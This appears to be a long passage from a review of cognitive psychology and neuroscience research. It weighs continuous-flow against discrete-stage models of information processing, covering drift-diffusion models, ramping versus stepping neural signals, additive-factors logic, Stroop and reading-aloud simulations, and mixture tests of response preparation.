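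In *A Psychophysiological Investigation of the Continuous Flow Model of Human Information Processing*, Coles, Gratton and colleagues (1985) had people respond to displays of letters by squeezing with the left or right hand, which let the researchers measure squeezes too weak to count as a response. They also recorded the P300, a brain signal whose timing they used to estimate how long the person took to evaluate the letters. The wrong hand could begin to squeeze before the correct hand completed its response. A warning tone before half of the displays made people respond faster but didn't change the evaluation time.

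From these results, Coles and colleagues concluded that three processes affect the speed and accuracy of a response. Evaluating the stimulus gradually activates the responses, a response may already be primed for reasons unrelated to the stimulus, and the two responses compete with each other.

The activity in the wrong arm is hard to explain if response preparation starts only after perception finishes, because someone who had already identified the middle letter would have no reason to move the wrong hand. The simplest explanation is that partial information about the display reached the response system before the person had separated the middle letter from its neighbours.

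A supporter of stages could reply that perception sometimes finishes with the wrong letter, and that a second pass corrects the mistake. Many wrong responses are weak, but that doesn't rule this out, since a full command that the person cancelled halfway would also leave only a small trace in the muscle. But on this account, perception has to run again while the first response is under way, so much of the simplicity of a strict sequence is lost.

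The flanker results are weaker evidence that the information was graded. Under Miller's asynchronous discrete-coding model, the brain could fully identify an S, send that identity to the response system all at once, and only later work out that the S wasn't in the middle. The wrong hand would start to move in that case too.

Gratton, Coles and colleagues, in *Pre- and Post-Stimulus Activation of Response Channels*, recorded movement-related electrical activity in the brain before and after the letters appeared. When the muscles began to respond, response activation was at the same level whether the response was fast or slow. We would expect this if activation climbs at different speeds on different trials and triggers the muscles at a fixed level. However, an all-or-none process that switched preparation fully on just before the movement would also give a constant level at that moment, so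 the signs of partial activation earlier in the trial are stronger evidence that activation builds gradually.

Gratton and colleagues could also use the potentials before the letters appeared to predict when fast responses would occur and whether they would be correct. If a person has already half-prepared one hand, that hand needs less further preparation to respond. Its response will be fast, but wrong if the letter calls for the other hand.

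### Accumulating evidence to a threshold

Evidence accumulation models describe this climb to a threshold mathematically. The most widely used is the drift-diffusion model, which Roger Ratcliff applied to memory in 1978. It represents the current state of a decision between two options by a single number, x, which changes according to

dx = v dt + s dW.

The drift v is the average rate at which evidence favours the correct option. It is large for easy stimuli and close to zero for very hard ones. The term dW is random noise, scaled by s. The decision starts at x = 0 and ends when x first reaches one of two thresholds, A for the correct option or −A for the wrong one. Luo, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Transitions in dynamical regime and neural mode during perceptual decisions*, describe this as the moment of commitment, after which further evidence no longer affects x. The reaction time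 is the time to reach a threshold plus a constant for seeing the stimulus and moving the hand.

With these thresholds, the model gives two simple formulas:

probability of an error = 1 / (1 + e^(2Av/s²))

mean decision time = (A/v) tanh(Av/s²).

The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as the value in brackets grows. The following values use s = 1, with times calculated in seconds and then converted to milliseconds.

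| Drift (v) | Threshold (A) | Mean decision time (ms) | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 231 | 27% |
| 1 | 1 | 762 | 12% |
| 2 | 1 | 482 | 2% |

Doubling the threshold makes a person slower and more accurate, and doubling the drift at that higher threshold makes them faster and still more accurate. Researchers can therefore use the model to separate how cautious someone is (the threshold) from how good their evidence is (the drift), which they cannot do from reaction time alone.

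It also explains why reaction times usually have a long tail of slow responses. On most trials x reaches a threshold fairly soon, but on a few the noise cancels the drift for a long time. Errors need no separate mechanism, because noise sometimes carries x to the wrong threshold before the drift can bring it back.

The simplest version predicts that errors take as long on average as correct responses, but people's errors are often faster or slower. To account for this, modellers let the starting point or the drift vary from trial to trial. A variable starting point produces fast errors, and a variable drift produces slow ones. The potentials that Gratton and colleagues recorded before the stimulus suggest that the starting point does vary. These additions improve the fit but make the model more flexible and so harder to refute.

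The cascade model and the drift-diffusion model both involve gradual change, but in a cascade, activation levels off once it matches its input. In the basic drift-diffusion model, evidence keeps adding up, so even weak evidence can become decisive if a person waits long enough. Some later models lie between the two by letting accumulated evidence leak away.

A good fit to the drift-diffusion model isn't evidence for continuous flow between processes, because x, like a rotating mental image, may change gradually but send nothing to later processes until it has finished changing. The case for flow also needs evidence that later processes respond to x while it is still changing. The muscle and brain recordings from the flanker task provide some of this evidence.

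### Do neurons ramp or step?

For many years, recordings from single neurons seemed to show accumulation directly. When a monkey judges which way a cloud of dots is moving, some neurons in its parietal cortex fire faster and faster until the monkey responds. Their average firing rate climbs more steeply when the motion is easier to see, much as x would.

In 2015 Kenneth Latimer and colleagues argued that these ramps might be an artefact of averaging across trials. They fitted two statistical models to the spikes (brief electrical pulses) of individual neurons. In the ramping model, the firing rate drifted noisily towards a threshold on each trial. In the stepping model, it jumped once, at a time that varied from trial to trial. The stepping model fitted most of the neurons better.

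Critics replied that the analysis relied on unproven assumptions about when the monkeys were accumulating evidence. They also argued that accumulation explained the existing data better than stepping did. Latimer and colleagues answered that they had shown only which of two models better described a set of spike trains, and that the other results their critics raised weren't relevant to that comparison.

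Part of the difficulty is that spikes reveal very little about a single trial. Genkin, Hughes and Engel (2021), in *Learning non-stationary Langevin dynamics from stochastic observations of latent trajectories*, show this by writing both hypotheses as versions of one equation:

dx/dt = −D dΦ/dx + √(2D) ξ(t).

We can picture x as the position of a ball on a bumpy surface. The potential Φ gives the height of the surface at each point, so the first term pushes the ball downhill. The second term pushes it at random, and D sets how strongly. A decision happens when the ball reaches either end.

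For the ramping model, the surface is a straight slope, so the push is the same everywhere and the ball follows a drift-diffusion process. For the stepping model, the ball starts between two barriers and jiggles there until an unusual run of noise carries it over one of them. It then quickly reaches the end. The experimenter can't see the ball, only spikes, which occur at random moments and whose likelihood depends on x. In the simulations by Genkin and colleagues, the spikes from the two surfaces looked much alike.

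Genkin and colleagues estimated the shape of the surface from the spikes instead of choosing between two ready-made shapes. With 200 simulated trials, the method recovered both the straight slope and the double barrier. But when they ignored that each trial ended with x at a boundary, the method added a large barrier to a surface that was really a straight slope. A barrier distinguishes stepping from ramping, so a faulty assumption about how trials end can make a gradual process look like a sudden one.

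The assumed sampling distribution, which describes how observations vary around the underlying state, also matters. Hamilos, Spedicato and colleagues (2021), in *Slowly evolving dopaminergic activity...*, cite earlier work suggesting that the choice of distribution can reverse whether data are classified as ramps or steps. The reversal occurred in synthetic data, where the true process was known, so the result of such a comparison may depend as much on the statistical model as on the brain.

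Hamilos and colleagues ran into the same problem in a study of dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in movement and reward. They trained mice to wait after a cue and then lick a spout for juice. In most experiments, a lick earned juice only if the mouse waited at least 3.3 seconds. The dopamine-producing cells contained a protein that glows more brightly when they are active. On average, the glow rose gradually between the cue and the lick. It rose faster before early licks than before late ones, but reached nearly the same height in both cases.

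When Hamilos and colleagues fitted a ramp and a step to each trial, about half the trials matched the ramp better and half matched the step better. The mice may have used two kinds of process, but noisy data from a single process could also split this way. The researchers therefore looked for patterns across all the trials that would differ between ramps and steps.

They first measured when the signal crossed a given height. A step crosses every height at the same moment, so the choice of height shouldn't matter. A ramp crosses a low height early in the trial and a high one shortly before the lick, so the crossing time should follow the lick time more closely as the height increases. The slope relating the two times was 0.46 for a low height, 0.70 for a middle one and 0.82 for a high one, as expected for ramps.

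They also aligned the trials on the best-fitting step in each trial before averaging. Real steps should have produced a clear step in the average, but it showed a brief spike on top of a continuing ramp. The muscle recordings and a control signal that didn't depend on cell activity changed slightly at the same time, which suggests that many of the supposed steps were traces of movement. Alignment tends to create steps even where none exist, so the lack of a clean step here is fairly strong evidence against real steps.

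The last test used the spread across trials. If trials step at different times, the spread should be greatest when half have stepped. In the mice, the spread fell steadily and was smallest at the lick.

According to these tests, a ramp describes the dopamine signal better than a step, but they don't settle the dispute about parietal neurons. The recorded light came from many cells at once, so if each cell stepped at a different time, their combined light would ramp on every trial. This would be the same artefact as before, caused by averaging over cells instead of trials. The task also involved judging time, so the signal may have reflected the expectation of a reward rather than evidence for one of two choices.

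The experiment does show that the gradual signal affected behaviour. When Hamilos and colleagues used light to activate the dopamine cells, the mice licked about a third of a second earlier on average than mice without the light-sensitive protein. Inhibiting the cells made them lick about a quarter of a second later. Activating the cells outside the task didn't make mice lick, so the stimulation seems to have changed the probability of a planned movement without directly triggering one. A gradual signal can therefore control when a sudden event is likely to happen.

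### Gradual accumulation, then abrupt commitment

Recent work on large groups of neurons suggests that gradual change and a sudden transition can both occur in the same decision. Luo and colleagues trained rats to listen to clicks from the left and right and turn towards the side with more clicks. The rats had to keep still for at least 1.5 seconds after entering the starting position. During the task, the researchers recorded from hundreds of neurons at a time in the frontal cortex and striatum, which are involved in choosing and preparing movements.

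They then used a neural network to find a small set of numbers that could account for the spikes, and to estimate what made those numbers change. Because the clicks came at random moments with gaps between them, the analysis could separate changes caused by a click from changes that continued without one. The method did not assume the drift-diffusion model or any other theory of decisions.

Two numbers were enough to describe the activity well. In the first phase of a trial, the clicks drove most of the change in activity. In the second phase, the activity changed direction sharply and continued to change largely by itself, with little effect from the clicks. Luo and colleagues interpret this transition as the moment when the rat makes up its mind.

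To test this, they built a simpler model that estimated the time of commitment on each trial from the neural activity. The estimates varied widely and were not tied to the start of the clicks or to the rat's response. If the estimates were right, clicks before the estimated time should influence the rat's choice and clicks after it should not. The rats' behaviour matched this prediction. This match is much better evidence for a transition than the estimates alone, which prove little because the simpler model assumes that a transition takes place.

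The results support the drift-diffusion model's claim that evidence accumulates until a commitment, after which further evidence stops mattering. They count against a common idea about how the brain implements the model, in which neural activity moves along a line as evidence arrives and settles at one of the ends. Luo and colleagues compared their flexible analysis with one that allowed only such arrangements, and the flexible one fitted better. Commitment seems to involve a change in what drives the activity, not just its arrival at the end of a line.

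Genkin, Shenoy and colleagues (2025), in *The dynamics and geometry of choice in the premotor cortex*, found a simpler picture in two monkeys. The monkeys judged whether a checkerboard contained more red or green squares and touched a target when ready. The experimenters recorded from the premotor cortex, which helps prepare movements. They used each neuron's spikes to estimate the shape of the potential and how that neuron's firing rate depended on x.

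The surface had nearly the same shape for most neurons. A smooth, almost straight slope led from the starting point to the correct choice, and a single barrier stood in front of the wrong one. The slope was steeper and the barrier higher for easier checkerboards, which would explain why the monkeys were faster and more accurate on them. This surface differs from both the straight slope of the ramping model and the double barrier of the stepping model. It implies that x usually moves gradually towards a correct choice, while a mistake requires noise to push it over a barrier.

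The neurons differed in how their firing depended on x, which could explain why some appear to ramp and others to step. A neuron whose firing rises evenly with x will ramp when x does, while one whose firing rises only within a narrow range of x will seem to jump as x passes through that range. Luo and colleagues' simpler model also reproduces both patterns from one shared process, so finding a neuron that steps doesn't show that the decision itself was sudden.

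The two studies differ partly because of their tasks. The monkeys responded as soon as they were ready, and the analysis ended each trial at the response, with x at a boundary, so there was no later period in which to find a separate commitment phase. The checkerboard also stayed the same throughout the trial, whereas the clicks gave Luo and colleagues separate pieces of evidence before and after the transition. The monkey results therefore neither contradict nor confirm the finding of an abrupt commitment.

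In both studies, areas that help prepare movements carried graded information before the animal had chosen, as continuous flow predicts. In the rats, however, accumulation stopped affecting the choice before the movement began, which is closer to the definition of a processing stage. Deciding and moving may overlap more in people working under time pressure. In the flanker task, the wrong hand can begin to respond and the correct hand still make the final response, and in Weindel and colleagues' contrast task, the movement seemed to start before the decision was over. The first sign of a movement is therefore a poor marker of commitment. A safer test is whether new evidence can still change the choice.

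## Does an additive result show that there are stages?

The usual inference from additive effects to stages starts with the finding that two factors have additive effects on mean reaction time. The effects would add if each factor changed the duration of a different processing stage, so the experimenter concludes that the factors affect different stages. Psychologists still reason this way. For example, *Additive Effects of Item-Specific and Congruency Sequence Effects in the Vocal Stroop Task* takes additive effects as a sign of separate stages and interacting effects as a sign of a shared one.

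An additive result doesn't show that there are stages, because something other than stages might also make the effects add. How strongly the result supports stages depends on how likely it would be under each rival explanation. Suppose we consider stages and one rival equally likely before the experiment. If stages would produce additive effects 90 per cent of the time and the rival 30 per cent, an additive result makes stages three times as likely as the rival. If the rival would also produce them 90 per cent of the time, the two remain equally likely.

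### How a cascade produces additive effects

The reason for McClelland's finding that rate effects on different processes add is easiest to see in a chain with one slow process, whose rate is kₛ, and two faster ones, with rates k₁ and k₂. Late in the trial, the slow process determines how quickly activation approaches its final level. If the person responds when activation reaches a fraction c of that level, the time taken is approximately

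t ≈ (1/kₛ) [ln(k₁/(k₁ − kₛ)) + ln(k₂/(k₂ − kₛ)) − ln(1 − c)].

Each faster process adds its own term to the sum, so changing k₁ changes the reaction time by about the same amount whatever the value of k₂, even though all three processes run at once.

We can check how good the approximation is with invented rates of 5 per second for the slow process and 20 and 25 for the two fast ones, and a threshold at 90 per cent of the final level. Halving the rate of 20 adds 76 milliseconds to the exact reaction time when the other fast process runs at its normal rate, and 74 milliseconds when the other process's rate is also halved. This interaction of 2 milliseconds is too small for an ordinary experiment to detect.

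By contrast, factors that change the quality of a process's output can interact even when they act on different processes. Suppose one process is so much slower than the rest that it alone determines how fast activation rises, at a rate of 5 per second. Activation normally levels off at 100, and the person responds when it reaches 50. One factor weakens the output of an early process by a fifth, and another does the same to a later process. Either factor alone lowers the final level to 80 and adds about 58 milliseconds to the response time. Both together lower it to 64 and add about 165 milliseconds, which is about 50 more than the sum of the separate effects.

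### Taking one of two routes

In the alternate-pathways model, each trial takes one of two routes to the response, and each factor affects only one route. Suppose a lamp and a tone come on together, and a person presses a button on noticing either. The person attends and responds to the lamp on half the trials and to the tone on the other half. Dimming the lamp adds 100 milliseconds to the lamp trials, so it adds 50 to the average response time. Softening the tone adds 160 milliseconds to the tone trials, or 80 to the average. Doing both adds 130 to the average, although no single trial contains both delays.

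If p is the proportion of trials that take the lamp route, and a(F) and b(G) are the average times for the two routes, then

mean RT = p a(F) + (1 − p) b(G).

The effects add as long as the factors don't change p. If dimming the lamp made people attend to the tone more often, the effects usually wouldn't add. The model is also implausible for many tasks. For example, someone who has to press the key opposite an arrow must both see the arrow and apply the rule on every trial.

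### Looking at variances and whole distributions

Models that predict the same averages may predict different amounts of variation around them. In 1993, Roberts and Sternberg used this difference to compare stage, alternate-pathway and cascade models on data from four experiments, which involved detection, identification, classification and overlapping tasks.

They strengthened the stage model by assuming that stage durations are statistically independent. The variance of the reaction time is then the sum of the stage variances, so factors that affect different stages should have additive effects on the variance as well as the mean. Under alternate pathways, the variance depends partly on how far apart the two routes are in time, so it can fall when both routes become slow. The table continues the lamp and tone example, assuming that times on each route have a standard deviation of 50 milliseconds.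 The last column shows what the model with independent stages predicts for the bottom row, given the other three.

| Condition | Mean (ms) | Variance with alternate pathways (ms²) | Variance with independent stages (ms²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright lamp, loud tone | 400 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Dim lamp, loud tone | 450 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Bright lamp, soft tone | 480 | 8,900 | 8,900 |
| Dim lamp, soft tone | 530 | 3,400 | 11,400 |

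If the two factors add d and e milliseconds to the mean, alternate pathways produce an interaction contrast of −2de in the variance. Here that is −2 × 50 × 80, or −8,000.

Roberts and Sternberg also used a summation test, based on a suggestion that Ashby and Townsend made in 1980. The test compares two kinds of sum. One adds a reaction time from the condition in which both factors are easy to one from the condition in which both are hard. The other adds a time from each of the two mixed conditions. Both kinds contain one easy and one hard version of each stage, so if the stages are independent, the sums should have the same distribution, including the same proportion of very fast and very slow values. Researchers can check this by forming every possible pair of times. In the example, alternate pathways would fail the test badly, because the variances of the two sums would be 5,900 and 13,900.

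Alternate pathways make a corresponding prediction about times that are pooled rather than added. A pool of the easy–easy and hard–hard trials should have the same distribution as a pool of the mixed trials, because each of the four signals (bright lamp, dim lamp, loud tone and soft tone) triggers the same number of responses in both pools. With the invented figures, each pool would have a variance of 7,175. Independent stages would give a variance of 11,175 for the easy–easy and hard–hard pool and 7,175 for the mixed pool.

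Roberts and Sternberg worked out which combinations of statistics the cascade model could produce and checked whether the data fell among them. They concluded that the data contradicted both the cascade and alternate-pathways models. The stage model did well, especially on the summation test. This is stronger evidence for stages than additive means, because the summation test covers the entire distribution of reaction times. If the stage model had failed that test, there might still have been stages, but with correlated durations.

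The result rules out the version of the cascade that McClelland proposed and Ashby developed mathematically in 1982, but not every kind of continuous flow. Suppose the threshold for responding is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and the final level of activation. The two-level cascade in the previous section would then produce exactly the same distribution of reaction times as two independent stages with exponentially distributed durations, so it would pass the summation test perfectly. But people would sometimes respond on almost no evidence, so we would expect many fast errors. Accuracy may therefore help distinguish models that produce the same reaction times.

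### The Stroop simulations

In the Stroop task, people name the ink colour of a colour word, ignoring its meaning. They are slower when the word "green" appears in red ink than when "red" does. Stafford, Ingram and Gurney had 20 people do the task with five levels of colour saturation, from pale to deep. The word matched the ink colour, contradicted it or had nothing to do with it. Paler colours and contradictory words both slowed people down, and the two effects were additive.

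A stage theorist could explain this by saying that people first work out the colour and then retrieve and pronounce its name. Stafford and Gurney (2011), in *Additive factors do not imply discrete processing stages*, tested whether a model without those stages could produce the same result. They started with a neural network from Cohen, Dunbar and McClelland's *On the Control of Automatic Processes* (1990). One pathway processes the colour and another processes the word, and both send activation to the same response units, which compete. Stafford and Gurney combined the network with Ratcliff's evidence accumulation model, which turned the network's output into reaction times.

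They built some versions with discrete stages and others in which all the information flowed continuously. Stafford's blog post about the work, *It isn't simple to infer cognitive modules from behaviour* (2012), reports that both kinds could produce additive effects, and that both could also produce interactions without any change to their architecture. The simulations are a useful test because the modellers knew whether each version contained stages. Stafford concluded that inferring stages from additive effects is a mistake.

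In 2013 Sternberg replied that additivity supports stages but doesn't imply them. He also disputed that the continuous model had produced additive effects. The figures below are his readings of the simulated results, in arbitrary units. If the effects were additive, the numbers in each row would be equal.

| Saturation | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra time for a contradictory word, compared with a neutral one | 1.77 | 1.10 | 1.00 | 1.12 | 1.47 |
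| Extra time for a neutral word, compared with a matching one | 2.15 | 1.25 | 1.04 | 1.00 | 1.04 |

The effects are roughly constant in the middle of the range but not at the palest colour. If the smallest difference in the first row were 60 milliseconds, the largest would be 106. The experiment could have detected a gap of that size, because the standard errors of its averages were about 5 milliseconds. Stafford and Gurney did not fit their models to the data, so their simulations don't show that continuous flow explains the results as well as stages do.

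Sternberg also objected to how the continuous model got even this close to additivity. Stafford and Gurney suggested that "information binding" may matter more for additivity than stages do. In the version of the model that they considered additive, the colour and word inputs were linked, so a paler colour also delayed recognition of the word. But recognising a word probably depends mainly on its brightness against the background, which the experiment kept constant. In a second experiment, people named the colour of a patch while a white word appeared elsewhere. The results were similar, even though changing the patch's saturation could hardly have made the word harder to read.

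These objections make the particular simulation a weak rival to stages, but they don't justify inferring stages from additivity. Sternberg replies more generally that every model known to produce additive means, including the cascade and alternate pathways, contains distinct processes that different factors influence selectively. On this view, additivity is better evidence that a task has parts that can change separately than that those parts run one after another.

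### Reading aloud

Reading researchers have used the same kind of evidence to argue for the opposite conclusion, that continuous models need a stage. Robidoux and Besner (2017), in *Reading Aloud*, note that all the major computational models of reading aloud used interactive activation, at least for known words. In these models, activation flows both forwards, as in a cascade, and backwards. For instance, seeing an F supports the word "frog", and "frog" then supports the letters R, O and G.

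The problem comes from an experiment O'Malley and Besner published in 2008. Skilled readers read aloud common and rare words in clear or degraded print. Some saw only words, while others saw the same words mixed with nonwords, which are pronounceable strings with no meaning.

| Mean reaction time (ms) | Clear print | Degraded print | Cost of degradation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Words only:** rare | 481 | 602 | 121 |
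| **Words only:** common | 470 | 576 | 106 |
| **With nonwords:** rare | 513 | 624 | 111 |
| **With nonwords:** common | 506 | 614 | 108 |

When the list contained only words, degradation slowed responses to rare words by 15 milliseconds more than responses to common ones. When the list also contained nonwords, the difference was 3 milliseconds, and O'Malley and Besner treated the effects as additive. A model of reading should be able to produce both patterns with the same words.

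Robidoux and Besner tested a version of the dual-route cascaded model, which Max Coltheart and colleagues developed. In this model, letters feed two routes, one that looks up whole words and one that converts letters into sounds by rule. Robidoux and Besner ran 137 of the words through the model and degraded them by weakening either the input to the letter-feature detectors or the connections from those detectors to the letters. They also ran the model with and without the backward flow along the word route.

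Weakening the connections produced an interaction at all but the mildest level of degradation. Weakening the input to the feature detectors gave additive effects when degradation was mild and an interaction when it was severe. Removing the backward flow made little difference. The model can't reproduce both the results with nonwords and the results with words alone just by varying the severity of degradation, because degradation slowed the human readers' responses to common words by almost the same amount in both cases, 108 and 106 milliseconds.

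Another attempt made a rival model rely more on converting letters to sounds when nonwords were present. That helped make the effects additive, but the model then made many mistakes on words with irregular spellings, such as "pint", and human readers did not.

Robidoux and Besner propose instead that people change how they process print. When they see only words, activation cascades throughout. When nonwords may appear, at least one early process finishes before it passes anything on, perhaps to keep the reader from mistaking a blurred nonword for a familiar word. This proposal fits both patterns, but it requires another process that detects the nonwords and switches between the two modes. The case also depends on the difference between two small interactions, one of 15 milliseconds and one of 3, and on no one having found a continuous model that does better.

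Additive effects of print quality and word frequency also appear in lexical decision, where people judge whether a string is a word, and researchers have reported them repeatedly since 1975. David Plaut and James Booth claimed in 2000 that their neural network reproduced these effects without stages. Besner, Wartak and Robidoux (2008) found that it did so only when degrading the print had a moderate effect. When the effect was smaller, degradation slowed rare words less than common ones, a pattern no one had reported in people, and when it was larger, degradation slowed rare words more. People's results stay additive over a wide range of degradation.

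The continuous Stroop model had the same weakness, since its effects were roughly constant only for middling colours. If there are stages and each factor affects a different one, the factors' effects should add at every level, as long as people keep doing the task in the same way. Testing several levels, from very easy to quite hard, is therefore a better test of stages than running more trials at two levels.

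A cascade can also gradually become a sequence of stages as we raise the threshold each process must reach before it passes anything on. *Neural networks simulation of a discrete model of continuous effects of irrelevant stimuli* represents Sternberg's stages, McClelland's cascade and a discrete model by Miller as versions of one network with different thresholds, and argues that discrete and continuous models are formally equivalent. This means there may be no general answer to which type is correct. We can still ask how high the threshold is in a particular task, and O'Malley and Besner's results suggest that it may change with the list of items.

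### What we can conclude from either result

Most models of reading are cascades, but the people who build them can still learn from a method designed for stages. Additivity is evidence that two factors affect different parts of the system, even if those parts overlap in time. Studies of people with brain damage also help identify separate parts, by showing which abilities someone can lose while keeping others. Additive effects also give modellers a pattern to reproduce, which can be hard to do with reading models.

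If we assume that there are stages, the method requires only one of Miller's three kinds of discreteness, discrete transmission. The transformation inside a stage can be continuous, and the code can be graded as long as the output meets the constant-output requirement. An additive result therefore can't show whether the processing within a stage is gradual.

Whether two effects add also depends on the scale of measurement. In the arrow example, dimming the arrow added 50 milliseconds under both rules. But the time rose by 12.5 per cent under the easier rule, from 400 to 450, and by 10.4 per cent under the harder one, from 480 to 530. Someone who analysed the logarithms of these times would therefore find an interaction. Sternberg calls reaction time a composite measure because several processes contribute to it. Durations are the right scale for successive stages because time spent in one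 stage adds to time spent in the next. For other measures, such as accuracy or probability, researchers need a separate reason to expect the contributions to add.

An interaction is even harder to interpret than additivity. It may mean that two factors affect the same stage, but factors that affect separate processes can also interact if those processes form a cascade or run at the same time. *A Critical Path Generalization of the Additive Factor Method* (Schweickert, 1978) analysed simultaneous processes with a technique for scheduling projects. Suppose two processes start together, one taking 200 milliseconds and the other 250, and the response needs both. Lengthening the shorter one by 80 milliseconds delays the response by only 30, because it would otherwise have finished 50 milliseconds before the longer one. Lengthening the longer one by 60 delays the response by 60. Making both changes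 also delays it by 60, rather than the 90 expected if the effects were additive, because the longer process still finishes last, at 310 milliseconds.

The interaction contrast is −30 milliseconds, although neither factor affects the other's process. Schweickert showed that the pattern of such interactions can partly reveal the order of the processes and set bounds on their durations. An interaction is therefore informative when its size and direction fit a definite schedule, but its existence alone doesn't show whether the two factors share a stage.

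## Can reaction times reveal hidden steps? Mixture tests and their critics

Additive effects can't show whether the change inside a single process is sudden or gradual. To find out, an experimenter can try to test people before the process finishes. Suppose a person has only half the time they need to prepare a response. They may be half-prepared on every trial, or fully prepared on half of the trials and unprepared on the others. Their average reaction time could be the same either way, but the individual times would be spread differently.

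Meyer, Yantis and colleagues (1985), in *Temporal properties of human information processing*, built a mixture test on this difference. They gave people a cue before the signal to respond and varied the interval between the two. The test checks whether reaction times after a medium interval are a blend of those with no cue and those after a long interval.

### What a blend looks like

Let f_U(t) be the distribution of reaction times with no cue, when the person is unprepared, and f_C(t) the distribution after a long cue, when the person is completely prepared. If preparation is all-or-none, the distribution after a medium cue must be

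f_P(t) = p f_C(t) + (1 − p) f_U(t),

where p is the proportion of medium-cue trials on which preparation has finished. The table shows invented results for 100 trials in each condition. The last column shows a true in-between state, with the person half-prepared on every trial.

| Reaction time (ms) | Unprepared | Fully prepared | Blend, p = 50% | Blend, p = 80% | In-between state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
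| 200–300 | 0 | 30 | 15 | 24 | 5 |
| 300–400 | 10 | 40 | 25 | 34 | 20 |
| 400–500 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 50 |
| 500–600 | 40 | 10 | 25 | 16 | 20 |
| 600–700 | 30 | 0 | 15 | 6 | 5 |

The even blend and the in-between state both have a mean of 450 milliseconds. But the blend contains many very fast and very slow responses, while half of the responses from the in-between state fall in the middle row. If D is the difference between the means of the two extreme conditions, then

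variance of blend = p × variance when prepared + (1 − p) × variance when unprepared + p(1 − p)D².

Here D is 180 milliseconds and each extreme has a variance of 8,900, so the even blend has a variance of 8,900 + 8,100 = 17,000. Its standard deviation is 130 milliseconds, compared with 94 for each extreme and 89 for the in-between state.

The difference is much harder to see if the cue has a small effect. If D equals the standard deviation of each extreme, an even blend has a standard deviation just 12 per cent larger than theirs. With 200 trials and bell-shaped distributions, the standard error of an estimated standard deviation is about 5 per cent, so an experimenter could easily miss the increase.

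The middle row of the table illustrates another prediction. The unprepared and fully prepared conditions both have 20 responses there, as does every blend. In general, if the two original distributions have the same height h at some time, any blend of them also has height ph + (1 − p)h = h. All the curves therefore cross there, at what psychologists call the fixed point. Ashby (2024), in *On using the fixed-point property of binary mixtures to discriminate among models*, credits Falmagne with discovering it in 1968.

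Two distributions can cross more than once. *Three Boundary Conditions for Computing the Fixed-Point Property in Binary Mixture Data* illustrates the property with one strategy that takes 700 milliseconds on average and another that takes 500, with standard deviations of 200 and 100. If both distributions were bell curves, they would cross at about 624 milliseconds and again at about 243, where there would be few responses. Every blend of the two would pass through both points.

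The crossing point is useful when an experimenter can't observe either extreme by itself. For example, people under time pressure may sometimes ignore the stimulus and guess, or they may always evaluate it but settle for less evidence. If they sometimes guess, and time pressure changes only how often, the distributions from different levels of pressure should share a crossing point. The test needs at least three levels, because any two different distributions cross somewhere. *Is There Evidence for a Mixture of Processes in Speed-Accuracy Trade-Off Behavior?* applies the test to this question. Van Maanen, de Jong and van Rijn (2014), in *How to Assess the Existence of Competing Strategies in Cognitive Tasks*, explain how to test statistically for a shared crossing point and provide software for it.

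The prediction holds only if the conditions differ just in the mixing proportion. If people also become tired, or respond more cautiously in one condition, the component distributions shift and the crossing point can move. *Specificity and sensitivity of the fixed-point test for binary mixture distributions* (2023) describes the assumptions as stringent and uses resampled real data to measure how the test's performance depended on the mixing proportion, the time people had spent on the task and the number of trials.

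A shared crossing point also does not prove that there are two states. A medium-cue distribution of 5, 35, 20, 35 and 5 responses would have the right number in the table's middle row, but no blend of the two extremes could produce it. Fitting the whole distribution is therefore a stricter test.

Reaction time also includes the time to see the signal and move the hand, but reaction times will still be a blend of two distributions if the state at the moment of the signal is all-or-none and everything afterwards depends only on that state and on independent noise. Ashby proves a similar result for recognition memory. If memory strength is a blend of two distributions, and decisions are faster when that strength is further from the person's criterion, then decision times are a blend too. Adding an independent time for the movement doesn't change this.

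### Catching preparation partway

In the simplest experiment by Meyer and colleagues, people pressed a key with the right index finger when they saw a right arrow and with the left index finger when they saw a left arrow. Before the arrow, they saw a string of letters as a cue. A word, such as TREE, meant that a right arrow would follow, and a nonword, such as MAFE, meant a left arrow. People responded only to the arrow, but if they identified the string in time, they could prepare the correct finger before the arrow appeared.

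In the long-cue condition, the string stayed on the screen for 700 milliseconds, long enough for people to read it and prepare fully. Another condition had no string. In the medium condition, the string appeared for about 200 milliseconds, and the experimenters adjusted this duration for each person so that reaction times fell midway between those in the other two conditions. In every condition, a brief warning signal came just before the arrow to keep people equally alert. Otherwise, a long cue might have sped people up simply by signaling that an arrow was about to appear.

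For each person, the computer found the three distributions that best fitted the data, with the middle one forced to be an exact blend of the other two. A chi-square statistic measured the remaining mismatch. If the blend were correct, this statistic would on average equal its degrees of freedom, which depend on the number of data categories and the number of quantities estimated. For one representative person, who did several hundred trials, it was 16.5 on 13 degrees of freedom. Chance alone would produce a mismatch at least that large about 22 per cent of the time, so the data gave no good reason to reject the blend. Meyer and colleagues reported a similar pattern for several other people. The medium cue also produced the largest variance of the three conditions, as we would expect from all-or-none preparation.

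The test still works if people are sometimes unprepared after a long cue. Suppose they are prepared on 95 per cent of long-cue trials and 50 per cent of medium-cue trials. The medium-cue distribution is still an exact blend of the other two, with a weight of 0.50/0.95, or about 53 per cent, on the long-cue distribution. The experimenter would slightly overestimate how often people had prepared, but would still infer the right number of states.

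The test can mislead if a medium cue introduces something new. Someone still reading the string when the arrow appears may respond more slowly than someone who saw no string. Those trials wouldn't match the no-cue distribution, so the test might reject the blend even though preparation was all-or-none. Külpe's objection applies here too, because the experimenter has to assume that "unprepared" means the same thing in both conditions.

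### Four responses instead of two

The results were different in a harder task. An arrow appeared in one of four positions in a row. People responded with the right hand to the two positions on the left and with the left hand to the two on the right, using the middle finger for outer positions and the index finger for inner ones. A word now meant only that the response would use the right hand, and a nonword that it would use the left, so people couldn't know which finger to use until they saw the arrow.

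The chi-square statistic for one person's right middle-finger responses was 30.6 with 6 degrees of freedom. If the blend were correct, a mismatch at least this large would occur about three times in 100,000. Reaction times after a medium cue were also less spread out than a blend would be, with short tails on both sides. Other people's middle-finger responses gave similar results, but index-finger responses still fitted the all-or-none pattern.

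Meyer and colleagues suggest that the number of preparatory states depends on how many responses are possible, how complicated the rule is, and which finger responds. Preparation may move in finer steps as the task becomes more demanding.

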